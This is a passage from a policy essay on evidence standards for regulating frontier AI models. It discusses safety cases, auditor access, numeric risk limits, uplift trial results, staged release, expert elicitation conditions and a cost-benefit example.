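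Critics of safety cases can say that no honest argument about a catastrophe will reach the necessary confidence, so a strict regulator would approve nothing and a lenient one would approve anything well written. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in AI researchers' existing safety cases when it compares them with established assurance methods. The DeepMind review gives more reason for hope. Outsiders spent about four person-months on it, with little help from the company, and produced specific questions that DeepMind could answer or test. A regulator could refuse approval until the company had answered or tested them, and then approve the model only for the use that the argument covers.

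Reviewers would also need to see private evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep and secure access to it, so they can publish conclusions without revealing the details. The regulator should choose the auditors, because developers may favour lenient ones.

### A number and a limit

Regulators of aviation and nuclear power state how much risk they accept. Ziosi and colleagues report that American aviation rules allow failures that prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI companies instead set thresholds for capabilities, without stating how much harm they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero on whether it expressed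 its risk tolerance even partly in numbers, and zero on public consultation about that tolerance.

Touzet and colleagues propose that developers should model the risks, independent experts should audit that modelling, and the regulator should compare the results with a limit set beforehand. This would stop a company from choosing a limit that its own product already meets.

The regulator also has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes using either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval. If the limit for the suspicious model is a doubling, the model passes on the average (1.42) but fails on the upper end (2.62). Raman and colleagues would treat an interval that includes the limit as a reason to run a larger study.

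A limit on deaths or epidemics is much harder to apply, because the regulator has to know how likely an attack was without the model. Suppose it accepts an added risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the model raises the risk by 42%. If the experts put the original risk at 1 in 1,000, the model adds 42 in 100,000, which is 42 times the limit. If they put it at 1 in a million, the model adds less than a twentieth of the limit and passes. The trial contributes the same 42% in both cases, so the result depends on the experts' guess about attackers.

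The main reason for scepticism about risk thresholds is the lack of past data to calibrate probability estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, reject such estimates for the risk from human-level AI on these grounds. Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range, but they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety because the harm could be devastating.

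Their argument justifies using an estimate to trigger further precautions. It gives much less support to using the same estimate to approve a model, because a panel that is a thousand times too optimistic would then approve a dangerous one. A safety margin helps only with smaller errors. The margin in the EU's code of practice, for example, has to allow for weak testing, later improvements in capability and ways around the safeguards.

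### Release in stages

Under staged release, the developer could open the suspicious model to a few hundred vetted users first, and to the public only after a review. Like NICE's managed access, each stage would be a conditional approval that the regulator could narrow or withdraw. The developer would have to report how often people asked for dangerous help, how often the filters failed and what users managed to do with the answers.

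Staged release has a serious flaw for this model, because vetted users are unlikely to include anyone who wants to make a weapon. As with NICE's leukaemia therapy, more follow-up would not answer the main question, so staged release would have to run alongside a larger trial with novices.

The other objection is that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Raman and colleagues suggest setting the danger level for open models well below human expertise, perhaps halfway to it. People who publish weights can reply that outside researchers need them to find faults. The regulator could meet part of that need by giving researchers supervised access before the release.

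Stages should also begin before public release, to cover the period when only the developer uses the model. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies decide on such internal use.

### Minimum conditions for expert estimates

Expert judgement enters into all five standards, if only to decide whether a laboratory result resembles real harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have hardly explored how well expert elicitation suits frontier AI. Until they do, a regulator has to borrow its rules from the older fields, whose experience supports at least these:

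- The party that relies on the estimates explains why no feasible test could answer the question in time, as NRC's staff asked at Yucca Mountain.
- Someone other than the developer chooses the experts and the method before any answers arrive, and the experts declare their interests.
- The experts estimate something countable, give ranges and can express very small probabilities, which the form in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees did not allow.
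- The record preserves each expert's own estimates and reasons, including those of dissenters.
- The report shows whether another reasonable way of combining the estimates would change the decision, as it could have for the pipe breaks.
- The experts also make short-term predictions, so that the regulator can check their calibration.
- The estimates expire when a new model, a new tool or a relevant test result appears.

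A regulator should not remove the last safeguard on the basis of estimates alone, even if they meet every condition. The NRC's draft rule on pipe breaks similarly kept the emergency cooling.

### Matching the standard to the harm

An AI regulator should choose a standard of evidence for each risk, based mainly on how bad the harm could be and whether the regulator could undo a mistake.

| | The regulator can undo a mistake | It cannot |
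|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | Act on observed harm, with a duty to test and report | Act on credible support, and release in stages |
| Catastrophic harm | Impose temporary safeguards on credible support; require a reviewed safety case before wide release | Require a reviewed safety case and a cautious threshold before any release |

The suspicious model belongs in the bottom left cell while it stays on the developer's servers, although nobody could undo an attack that happened before the regulator switched it off. If the developer publishes the weights, the model moves to the bottom right cell, and the developer has to prove more about the same system.

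The cost of the measure matters too. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of harm. Suppose also that the model creates a 1% chance of one if it more than doubles novices' success, and no chance otherwise. With a 13% probability of such uplift, the expected loss is

0.13 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $130 million.

The regulator can justify keeping the filters on and running a larger trial if together they cost $20 million and prevent most of that loss. It could not justify withdrawing the model if the public would lose $10 billion in benefits. The 1% is the weakest number in the calculation, since no trial can measure it. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be only $1.3 million, and the filters and the trial would cost more than they saved.
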